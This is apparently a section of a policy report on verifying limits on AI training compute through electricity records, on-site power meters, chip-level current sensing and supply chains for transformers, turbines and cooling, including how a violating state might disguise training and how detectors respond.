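Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set numerical limits. One is the draft treaty on superintelligence. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The loads below are for a one-month run exactly at the limit.

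| Proposal | Prohibited above | Load | Licensed or monitored above | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4 MW | 10²² FLOP | 14 kW |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 MW | no figure | |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.4 GW | 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.4 GW | 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 MW |

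A load of 1.4 GW is comparable to those of the largest data centers in the world, and even a year-long run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 110 MW. A load of 14 kW, about what ten H100s draw, is too small to identify in utility records. The draft treaty also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That many chips draw about 22 kW, so enforcing this rule would also require a different kind of evidence.

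The two proposals with the highest compute limits also cap the speed of a computing system. Power data suit a speed cap better than a limit on total compute, because electrical load is also a rate and the verifier doesn't need to know how long a run has lasted. *A Narrow Path* sets its cap at 10¹⁹ operations per second, and *Keep the Future Human* at 10²⁰. If the caps refer to peak speed, they correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, or 14 and 140 MW. A system running at the lower cap would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a violator who wanted to get there sooner would break the speed cap long before the compute limit. An operator who slowed the system down to reduce its load would be complying with the speed cap.

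The draft treaty sets its much lower limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and its drafters consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They also note that several models near the frontier needed only slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, estimating about 4 × 10²⁴ for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. By the conversion above, repeating either run in a month would take between 5 and 7 MW. Both loads are below the 10 MW at which satellite searches seem to start failing, so finding these sites would depend largely on electricity records.

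### How many other customers look the same

Whether electricity use can reveal undeclared computing depends on how many innocent customers have a similar load. Pilz and Heim estimate that in 2023 the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers larger than 10 MW. That range is the sum of their ranges for sites above 100 MW (110 to 225) and sites between 10 and 100 MW (225 to 1,100). For all data centers above 0.1 MW, they estimate 10,000 to 30,000. The ranges for both totals are 70 percent intervals.

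Pilz and Heim calculated the figure for the largest sites by adding up what big technology companies report, then checked the sum against the industry's total power use. The figure for mid-sized sites builds on the figure for the largest sites, so any error in the latter carries over.

The growth since 2023 has been large. The 96 AI data centers in Epoch's catalog alone have a combined capacity of 19.6 GW, an average of about 200 MW each. At 60 to 80 percent of capacity, they would draw 12 to 16 GW, a quarter to a third of Pilz and Heim's estimate for the entire industry.

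Most data centers do not do AI work. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that other uses account for over 80 percent of data center power. Many flat loads are not data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That is an average of 75 MW per mine, and the largest reach 500 MW.

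| One-month run | Load | Data centers of similar size or larger, worldwide (2023) | Other customers with a continuous load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 140 MW | 110 to 225 above 100 MW | Large cryptocurrency mines, aluminum smelters |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 MW | 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW | Most cryptocurrency mines, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
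| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4 MW | Somewhere between the counts for 10 MW and 0.1 MW | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |

At a threshold of 140 MW, a verifier could visit every site. Pilz and Heim estimate that about 20 percent of all data centers are in China. If the share is the same among the largest, China had 22 to 45 of them in 2023, and perhaps a few times as many now. The draft treaty's commentary proposes adding the smelters to the list and inspecting all of them to make sure that none has become a secret data center. By the tenth day of the agreement, inspectors would be investigating every site with an unusually high load. One visit would be enough in most cases, because the inside of a data center is easy to recognize. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to distinguish because they are also full of chips, so the inspector would need to look at the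 hardware.

In a large country, a list of electricity customers at the 14 MW level would include hundreds of data centers and much of the country's heavy industry. Inspectors with generous rights under an agreement could work through that list over months. They could not do so at 1.4 MW, because the list would also include supermarkets. At 100 kW, Koopmanschap and Barten count millions of comparable customers in the United States alone.

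Their own ratings are more cautious than those in the treaty's commentary. They judge that power monitoring works for 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner doesn't try to hide them, and only partly for 10,000 or 1,000. If the owner does hide them, which is the relevant case for an agreement between rivals, they expect monitoring to work partly at 100,000 and not at all at 10,000 or below.

### Sites that generate their own power

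The main reason for this pessimism is that a site may not use the grid. If the owner generates electricity on site, the utility has no meter reading to report, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation fairly easy at any scale. They add that it may become normal under policies that encourage data centers to supply their own power. A large computing site without a large grid connection would then not be suspicious in itself.

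On-site generation leaves physical traces in place of the missing record, such as the gas turbines that aerial photographs revealed at xAI's Memphis site. A gas turbine turns roughly a third to two fifths of its fuel's energy into electricity, so a 14 MW site would burn fuel at a rate of 35 to 42 MW and release the difference as hot exhaust. The site would therefore give off more heat for a thermal satellite to detect than a data center that buys its power. The fuel arrives by pipeline, truck or ship, and the supplier keeps records of deliveries. But the supplier is in the same country as the utility, so a foreign verifier would have the same trouble getting its records.

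A nuclear reactor doesn't need steady fuel deliveries. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They conclude that a state could covertly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a training run, though not easily. At 100 MW, one such reactor could power about 70,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks. The state would have to take a reactor from a warship or build another, and foreign intelligence services watch for both. The United States and China are among the few countries with this option.

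Wasil and colleagues raise the case of a data center at a power plant, where the electricity would never pass through a customer's meter. The remaining sign would be that the plant delivers less electricity to the grid than it should. At a 1 GW plant, a 14 MW data center would take 1.4 percent of the output, which a verifier could easily mistake for ordinary variation. A 140 MW data center would take 14 percent, which would be harder for the operator to explain.

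### Better chips shrink the load

All the loads above are for the H100, a chip from 2022. Scher and Thiergart, writing in 2024, cite a rate of improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year. Newer figures are lower. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the trend at 1.4 times a year, which halves the power for a fixed amount of computing about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a topic page updated in 2026, still gives roughly the same rate. The difference adds up. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in one month, the two rates imply the following loads:

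| Years of progress beyond the H100 | At 1.4 times a year | At 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 MW | 140 MW |
| 2 | 71 MW | 55 MW |
| 5 | 26 MW | 13 MW |
| 8 | 9.5 MW | 3.3 MW |

Today, a verifier could find a large enough run by visiting every electricity customer that uses as much power. The power needed for that run falls below 10 MW after about eight years at the slower rate, and after less than six at the faster rate.

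Chips already in use lag behind the best ones on the market. Epoch's figures for Google's third building in Omaha imply 0.7 kW of computing power capacity per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.27 kW per H100 in an H100 server. A state with chips like Google's could therefore do the runs in the tables above on a little over half the power.

Better training methods make the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If chips also become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, the power needed to reproduce a given model falls about fourfold annually. A month-long training run that needs 140 MW now would need about 8 MW in two years. To keep such models out of reach, the parties to an agreement would have to lower its compute threshold, and each reduction would move the forbidden runs further into the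 range of power that supermarkets and hospitals use.

According to Epoch, the power needed to train frontier models has been doubling every year, because developers increase their computing faster than chips become more efficient. Electricity records should therefore remain useful for detecting a state that tries to overtake everyone else through scale alone. They will become less useful for detecting a state that wants to cross a fixed computing limit, because more efficient chips will let it do so with less power.

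The power a violator needs also depends on who made its chips. The efficiency trend describes the leading products, and a country that builds its own chips outside the established supply chain would probably start with less efficient ones, as SMIC has to because its lithography machines are older. It would then need more power for the same run. Chips from an independent factory are the most likely to be missing from a verifier's count, but for some years they may also be the easiest to find by their electricity use.

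## Measuring power inside a declared data center

Inspectors at a declared data center could install their own meter and record the load many times a second, instead of relying on a utility's records. Baker and colleagues count such off-chip sensors among their six layers of verification. The advantage of these sensors is that their readings never pass through the chip. A chip has its own power counter, but the operator's software reads it and could report invented figures or replay old ones.

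A power meter might help to establish how much computing the site did, based on total energy, and whether any of it was training, based on how the load changed over time. The evidence so far suggests that power is a poor measure of the amount of computing but a fairly good sign of training.

### How much computing a given amount of energy allows

A site's energy use sets only a loose limit on its computing, because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured this variation in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* by running matrix multiplications on an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, in 60 combinations of settings. The most efficient combination used 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and the least efficient used 19.5, about 25 times as much.

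Most of that range comes from the number format. Multiplying 32-bit numbers uses more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit numbers, and the format alone changed the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a factor of 1.9, because transistors use energy when they switch and some values cause more switching. Changing where the chip fetched the numbers from made a difference of only 4 percent. The researchers could not vary the clock speed and voltage, but they estimate that these would add a factor of about 1.5. A power meter does not show the number format or any of these other settings.

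Even a verifier who knows the number format of the declared work faces a range. For 16-bit numbers, an operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, including honest work at the top of the range. If the declared work actually cost less, the difference is energy that the verifier cannot account for. The chip's idle power is also uncertain, by about 41 watts. The ceiling on hidden computing follows from these ranges:

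unexplained energy = declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per operation) + (highest − lowest idle energy)

hidden operations ≤ unexplained energy ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

There is a second ceiling, because the hidden operations must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the declared work uses 42 percent of that capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second, the range in energy per operation leaves 143 watts unexplained, and idle power brings the total to 184 watts. The least energy-intensive operations that the researchers measured use at least 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power about 361 trillion of them per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. These are 8-bit operations, which the A100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so they would just fit into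 the remaining 58 percent of the time. Less declared work would leave less unexplained energy, and more would leave less free time, so 1.16 is the worst case.

A real violator might not reach this ceiling, which requires every uncertain quantity to take its most favorable value at once. To test how much work could be hidden in practice, the researchers ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, but one job in each pair included extra work, up to 41 percent of the chip's capacity. If the verifier knows only the total energy and the declared work, the most that a power meter could miss is therefore between 41 and 116 percent of capacity.

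Each row of this table adds a condition to those above it, and the extra information lowers the ceiling. The last column applies the A100 fractions to the peak capacity of a site with 10,000 H100s. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the same ranges for the H100.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Ceiling on hidden computing, as a share of capacity | At 10,000 H100s over 30 days |
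|---|---|---|
| The declared work and its number format | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Also the energy that the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the AI computations measured | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Also that the chip was warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

These conditions are hard to meet. Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator ran it, and no method for finding that speed is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the ceiling stays at about 1. The third row is an assumption about the violator. The 0.51-picojoule operations multiply zeros, which trains nothing, whereas operations in two configurations of a real language model's layers use at least 2.53 picojoules. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all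 useful computing uses that much energy.

A milder assumption, that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, lowers the first ceiling from 1.16 to 0.66. The paper treats this as reasonable for frontier training. The assumption is less safe for an H100, which can train in an 8-bit format that the A100 lacks.

Even under the lowest ceiling in the table, a site with 10,000 chips could exceed the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month. That ceiling would rule out a 10²⁵ FLOP run at the site in the same period, but not at a site ten times as large. The tighter ceilings also rely on re-running declared work, which is already part of chip-based verification, so they show how a meter could supplement chip records more than how it could replace them.

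The published ceilings may also be too low for practical use. The researchers tested one model of chip and read the energy from the chip's own counter, which they trusted as a laboratory instrument. A meter on the power feed would also record cooling and conversion losses, which would widen the range. No version of the calculation exists for a whole facility, where the operator can divide the declared work among thousands of chips however it likes.

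Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours instead of converting energy to operations. A meter can show when chips are active, so the verifier could compare the active chip-hours with the hours that the declared work should have taken. If the chips were also doing undeclared work, the declared work would appear to take longer than it should. But the verifier would need to know how efficiently the declared work can run, and a chip's useful output can range from under 1 percent to around 90 percent of its peak. If the verifier underestimates the efficiency, a violator can use the spare hours for undeclared work. Overestimating it would lead the verifier to accuse honest operators whose code is slow.

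### Why training has a rhythm

Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips working in sync. In each training step, every chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results before starting the next step. They draw more power while computing than while exchanging results, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each step, about once a second.

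Serving a finished model to users also makes the load fluctuate, but separate servers respond to requests at different times, so their fluctuations partly cancel. The combined swing of 100 independent servers is only about 10 times that of a single server, compared with 100 times for 100 servers in a synchronized training run. The swings from synchronized training are large enough that data center and grid operators already treat them as an engineering problem.

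The rhythm also drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip and one overheating processor or congested network link slows the whole run. Such faults can cut a run's speed by tens of percent for seconds to hours, and the daily temperature cycle shifts it by another 1 or 2 percent. A test for a peak at one fixed frequency therefore misses a run whose frequency keeps changing.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a moving frequency. Their tracker cuts a five-minute recording of the load into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it measures how strongly the load oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the median for that frame. It then looks for the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without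 jumping around:

score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) ÷ number of frames

Strength is the logarithm of the power at a frequency relative to the median, and each jump to a neighboring frequency carries a penalty of one unit. A training run leaves a continuous line that the path can follow, even if the line bends. The noise from serving users leaves only scattered bright spots, and the penalty for moving between them exceeds the strength gained.

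The researchers tested the tracker on simulated power data from data centers in which one large job used nine-tenths of the power and several small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The tracker was used to classify the large job as either training a model or serving one. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 percent of recordings where the large job was serving a model, it detected every training run at moderate drift and 96 percent at the most extreme drift. A conventional fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent of runs with no drift but only 23 percent at moderate drift.

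A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33 percent with one reading a second, and nearly as far when each reading was averaged over a full second, because the rises and falls cancel out. A monthly or even minute-by-minute utility record would therefore not show the rhythm.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. The researchers therefore combine the recordings. For each one they calculate *p*, roughly the share of innocent recordings that score at least as high, and convert it into a factor:

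factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*)

The verifier multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A recording that scores higher than 99 percent of innocent ones has a factor of 5, so five in a row would raise the alarm. At an innocent site the factors average 1, and the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. This guarantee holds only if one false alarm does not make the next more likely, which may not be true at a real site with a persistent source of interference. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test raised three false alarms.

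### What it costs to hide the rhythm

The same study tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, assuming the operator knows exactly how the detector works. At 43 of the settings, the tracker still detected at least 95 percent of the five-minute recordings. The strongest disguise hid 73 percent of the recordings, but a violator would have to keep using it for the whole run. The combined test caught 44 percent of 200 disguised runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day.

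Longer monitoring would add little, because 25 of the 200 runs left too weak a trace for the evidence ever to build up. The 87 percent detection rate is an average over runs whose rhythm the simulation set at random. Whether a run escaped detection depended partly on its rhythm, so a well-informed violator might escape more than 13 percent of the time by choosing a suitable one.

The disguise slowed learning in a small language model, which needed 93 percent more data, and therefore 93 percent more compute, to reach the same quality as without it. Adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise reduced the penalty only to 81 percent. The model had just 30 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so the penalty for a frontier model could be quite different.

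A violator who needs almost twice the compute has to hide almost twice as many chip-hours, which makes every other check on the site more effective. But if compute needs fall threefold each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, better methods would offset a 93 percent penalty in about seven months.

### Sensors closer to the chip

A facility meter measures the total power used by everything in the building. A sensor on a single chip provides a much more detailed signal. The studies of chip-level sensing use measurements of real hardware.

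In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models, in training and in use, and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. From five seconds of data, their classifier sorted the work into training, use of a finished model, and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because the current becomes unusually quiet when the chip updates the model. Most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, and the classifier did nearly as well with a small fraction of the readings, so a cheaper probe might be enough.

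The researchers tried four ways of disguising training. The classifier still detected at least 99 percent of training under three of them, even when it had not learned from examples of that disguise. Under the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model, and adding a rule that looks for the update itself raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a disguised run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

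The chip's own counters can do almost as well with only one reading a second. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used nine built-in measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine types of Nvidia chip. Its classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of that other work as training. It also worked well on types of chip it had not been trained on. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest disguises, which were designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.

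However, these results hold only if the operator cannot falsify the counters. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the chip would need a protected way to read the counters, signed transmission to the verifier and a guarantee that nobody has replaced the monitoring software, all of which are forms of chip-based verification. The outside probe cannot take most of the nine measurements, but its reading does not depend on trusting the chip.

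There is less reason to be confident that a classifier built in one laboratory will work in another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to his own recordings, which he made with the same type of chip and a similar probe. One classifier caught all three hidden training runs of a particular kind but also wrongly flagged every recording of a model processing users' prompts. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4 percent of those prompt-processing recordings but missed one of the three hidden runs completely. A verifier could not have known in advance which result to expect.

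Kimpson's own approach needs no examples of training. The verifier records the operator's declared work and then flags anything that looks different. In a day of monitoring, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, some only five seconds long, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time.

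The method is only as reliable as its recordings of declared work. If the verifier leaves out a declared activity, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the chip performs it, so the mistake is obvious. If the operator corrupts the recordings, the monitor can miss training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later run known undeclared work to check that the alarm still responds. Recordings also go out of date quickly. When the reference was a short recording from a single day, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

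An alarm from this method means the chip did something undeclared, which might be training, a scientific calculation or an unplanned change in the service. If an agreement requires operators to declare all work at a site, that could justify an inspection. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation without establishing a violation.

No chip-level study tested more than eight chips at once, and false alarms increase with the number of chips. If each of 10,000 chips set off one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 1,100 an hour. A large training run uses many chips, so the verifier could choose to respond only when hundreds of chips set off alarms at the same time. That should remove most independent false alarms, but a software update that changes every chip's behavior at once would still set off all the alarms.

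### Where the rhythm can mislead

The facility-level results are the most relevant to an agreement, because a few meters could cover a whole building, but they have the weakest evidence. Nobody has tested them with meters at a real data center. The simulated training load follows published descriptions of data center power, in which consumption drops by about 30 percent during each exchange. Companies keep detailed measurements private, so nobody has been able to check the model fully against them. The researchers themselves devised the simulated load from serving users, and the alarm threshold depends on it. At a real site, the verifier would have to reset the threshold using recordings from periods known to be free of training.

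The tracker detects a regular cycle, but training isn't the only possible source. Processing a large batch of documents with a finished model repeats the same steps and may produce a similar rhythm. A pool of servers that only reads prompts, or a scientific program that loops about once a second, may do the same. An A100's own power management created an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied, though this should fade in a large cluster, where the chips' controllers do not act in step. A verifier could study each site and ignore known sources of interference, but would then be less able to detect training at those frequencies.

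Permitted training is a harder problem, because a site that legally trains small models, below the compute threshold, also has a training rhythm in its power draw. The tracker cannot show which job produced the rhythm or how large that job is. To find out, the verifier would have to go back to total energy, which is an uncertain measure. The rhythm is therefore most useful at a site whose owner has declared that it does no large-scale training.

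Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth the load and hide the rhythm from the meter. Grid operators also want smoother loads, so a verifier could not treat the batteries as evidence of a violation. The verifier could place a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries, whose charging and discharging would follow the rhythm. If the batteries are inside the server racks, the meters must go there too, which requires more meters and more intrusive access.

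Asynchronous training, in which chips don't wait for one another, has no common rhythm to detect. The study tested only synchronized training with steps of about a second, so its results don't cover this case. Methods that reduce communication between chips, mainly of interest for runs divided among several sites, could also make the pattern weaker or slower. Asynchronous training has generally been less efficient, but if developers adopted it for ordinary reasons, the absence of a rhythm would no longer be good evidence that no training was under way.

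### What the verifier needs from the host

A meter at the building's power input or on a rack can be added to an existing data center without changing the chips. Baker and colleagues consider this a major advantage over security features inside the chip, which may require replacing hardware and trusting a supplier in the country under suspicion. Inspectors could still meter a rack of chips from an independent factory that refused to build in such features.

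More precise measurements take more equipment. Baker and colleagues estimate that small margins of error might require one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Measuring a single chip accurately may also require changes to the server around it, which would involve the server's manufacturer. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper, but the parties would have to accept that a small share of the computing goes unexplained. Baker and colleagues expect off-chip sensors to suit the early years of an agreement best, because that unexplained share matters more as compute needs fall.

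The host also has to admit inspectors and let them return. They would seal the meters, check the seals, and look for power cables or backup generators that bypass the meters. Gargiulo and Kulp think probes on individual chips would probably need continuous on-site monitoring. The host will want assurance that the meters do not leak its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest following nuclear inspections, where inspectors read the meters on site under supervision and the host may take apart a random sample of them.

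Power meters can help inspectors verify, without chipmakers' cooperation, that a declared data center does only what its owner reports. They cannot find undeclared data centers, because inspectors can install meters only at sites they know about and have permission to enter.

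## Power and cooling equipment as a supply chokepoint

Equipment orders might reveal an undeclared data center well before it opens. A large site needs transformers, cooling equipment and either a grid connection or its own generators, and the owner has to arrange for these before the chips can be used. Much of this equipment is now scarce, with waits of several years. A verifier that could no longer track AI chips from the factory might therefore try to track transformers or turbines instead.

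No power or cooling equipment has all four of the properties that make AI chips useful to track: few companies make the chips, they have little use outside AI, a verifier can count and identify them, and they go out of date quickly. Operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on the economics of data centers. Such a short life helps a verifier because any count misses some existing chips, and the error shrinks as those chips wear out or fall behind newer ones.

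### Transformers

Transformers lower the voltage of electricity from long-distance power lines to a level that customers can use. A big data center usually needs several large transformers of its own. The average wait for a transformer rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. In January 2026, the chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, said in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026) that waits were still as long as 40 months.

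The consultancy Rystad Energy counts more than 260 transformer makers with around 400 plants, so long waits for transformers don't mean that only a few companies make them. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* reports that these plants could produce 4,700 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of power transformers in 2025. One GVA of transformer capacity can carry roughly one gigawatt.

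That total may be too high for large transformers alone. *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (International Energy Agency [IEA], 2025) projects in one scenario that the world's transformers will have a combined capacity of 28,000 GVA in 2040. Factories producing 4,700 GVA a year could replace all of them in six years. Rystad may be counting smaller transformers that the IEA leaves out, and factories may produce less than their capacity.

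China makes much of the world's supply of transformers. China Daily, a state newspaper, attributes to the IEA an estimate that China has about 60 percent of global transformer production capacity. REN21 (2026), a renewable energy policy network, gives the same share. An official of the China Machinery Industry Federation puts it at more than half, according to BCCCI's *China’s transformer output exceeds 300b yuan in 2025*. These figures may not be independent, but the IEA's trade data also show a large industry, with China accounting for a quarter of world trade in power transformers in 2023. China also produces about a third of the special steel used in their cores.

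Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China produced only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. When a Chinese data center buys foreign chips, the foreign seller has a record of the sale. The data center can buy transformers from Chinese manufacturers, which leaves no such record abroad.

Every other large user of electricity also needs transformers. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) projects in its central case that data centers will account for slightly less than 10 percent of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030. Their share of transformer orders could differ, but most new transformers will go elsewhere. Many will replace old ones. In the IEA's 2040 scenario, advanced economies replace an average of 8 percent of their transformer capacity every year.

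Large transformers are easy to identify. The manufacturer designs each one with the buyer to suit the local grid, the expected load and the available space, so it knows much about the site before building the transformer. Industrial buyers tend to order smaller, more standardized units, so the manufacturer learns less about their sites.

Transformers' long life is a greater problem. Wood Mackenzie gives a design life of 35 to 40 years, so a count of new sales would miss decades of existing stock. An old transformer also works nearly as well as a new one, whereas even a ten-year-old chip would be almost useless for training a leading model.

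### Gas turbines

Data centers that cannot get enough power from the grid often generate their own, usually with gas turbines. The turbine industry looks more like the chip industry in how concentrated it is. Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch* reports that three companies control more than 70 percent of production: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan.

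The leading producers can make 50 to 60 GW of gas turbines a year, according to the IEA. Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power* reports, from IEA data, that worldwide orders reached a 25-year high of 130 GW in 2025. Unfilled orders have therefore piled up. In August 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reported backlogs of 116 GW for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 32 to 35 GW for Mitsubishi, or about four years of production at the IEA's figure. GE Vernova's total includes reserved production slots as well as firm orders, so some of those turbines may never be built.

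The IEA's figures suggest that only a small share of turbines goes directly to data centers. Buyers in the United States ordered about 54 GW in 2025, and the IEA could link about 10 percent of that, or some 4 percent of world orders, to data centers. Utilities may have ordered other turbines partly to serve data centers through the grid. Another 24 GW of the American orders were for states with high or fast-growing data center demand. Even if all 24 GW were for data centers, the combined total would be less than a quarter of world orders. AlgeriaTech, a less authoritative source, reports that about a fifth of GE Vernova's backlog is tied to data centers.

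Elsewhere, turbines mostly supply ordinary power grids. An executive at Mitsubishi's power business told S&P Global that Saudi Arabia orders more gas turbines than any country except the United States. A verifier could count large turbines at the factory and track them to their destination, but that would usually be a power plant serving the grid.

Turbines last for decades, and a data center can run without them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that smaller turbines have shorter waits and that some operators use piston engines. The three leading turbine companies could still make it harder for a country with a weak grid and no turbine industry to power a large site. They would have much less influence over China, which generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has more than enough power and land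 to run every chip it can plausibly produce.

### Cooling equipment

Chillers, cooling towers, pumps and fans are the hardest of these goods to control. Carrier and Trane in the United States, Daikin in Japan and Midea in China all make large chillers, and many other companies make the simpler parts. Hospitals, offices and factories buy the same equipment, which makes satellite images of small data centers hard to interpret.

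A sudden large order for liquid cooling equipment that goes inside server racks would be better evidence of AI than an order for chillers. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, which has made liquid cooling increasingly necessary. But this equipment consists mainly of metal plates, pumps and pipes, and a country able to make its own AI chips would probably have little trouble making it too.

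### Grid connections

Only the local grid operator can give a site permission to connect to the grid. The request must state where the site is and how much power it needs. It is more informative than a transformer order because the verifier learns the location directly.

Data centers also account for a disproportionate share of requests for large grid connections. In Texas, the queue for large loads, mainly data centers, grew more than 3.5 times between 2024 and 2026, according to the IEA. Waits for a connection can reach five to ten years in many places. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20 percent of the data center capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

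Many planned projects are never built, however. A developer may file requests in several places and build in only one. The IEA used satellite images to follow 50 GW of planned on-site power projects in the United States, and in February 2026 construction had not begun on 75 percent of that capacity. A verifier that treated every request as a data center would spend much of its time monitoring sites where nothing is being built.

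The long queues are also weak evidence of how fast a government could connect its own secret project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that officials in the United Arab Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to put AI infrastructure first. According to the IEA, developing an extra-high-voltage line takes about a year and a half in China and an average of eight years in Europe and the United States. A government could also reuse a closed factory's connection, perhaps without a new request.

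### What a 100 MW site would need

Suppose a site has a total load of 100 MW, enough to run about 70,000 H100s. It might have three main transformers of 60 megavolt-amperes (MVA) each, so that two could carry the full load if the third failed. The three together would have a capacity of 180 MVA, or 0.18 GVA.

If the site generates its own power, it needs spare turbines as well. The IEA estimates that on-site generating capacity has to exceed the load by 30 to 70 percent to be reliable enough for a data center. With 50 MW turbines, this means three or four of them. (The IEA worked out the margin for a 1 GW site, and a smaller site may need a larger one.)

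Nearly all the site's electricity becomes heat, so it needs about 25 chillers, plus a few spares, if each can remove 4 MW. About 83 MW of the site's power would go to computing equipment if total power is 1.2 times IT power, as in Epoch's estimates. The table's chiller comparison uses the 20 GW of AI servers that the IEA expects the world to add each year by 2030.

| Equipment | Needed for 100 MW | Share of world supply |
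|---|---|---|
| Main transformers | 3 of 60 MVA | 0.004% of annual production capacity |
| Gas turbines, if the site makes its own power | 3 or 4 of 50 MW | 0.25–0.4% of the leading makers' annual capacity |
| Chillers | 25 to 30 of 4 MW | 0.4% of the cooling needed for one year's new AI servers, and less of all chillers |
| AI chips | 70,000 H100-equivalents | 0.5% of the 15 million delivered by November 2025 |

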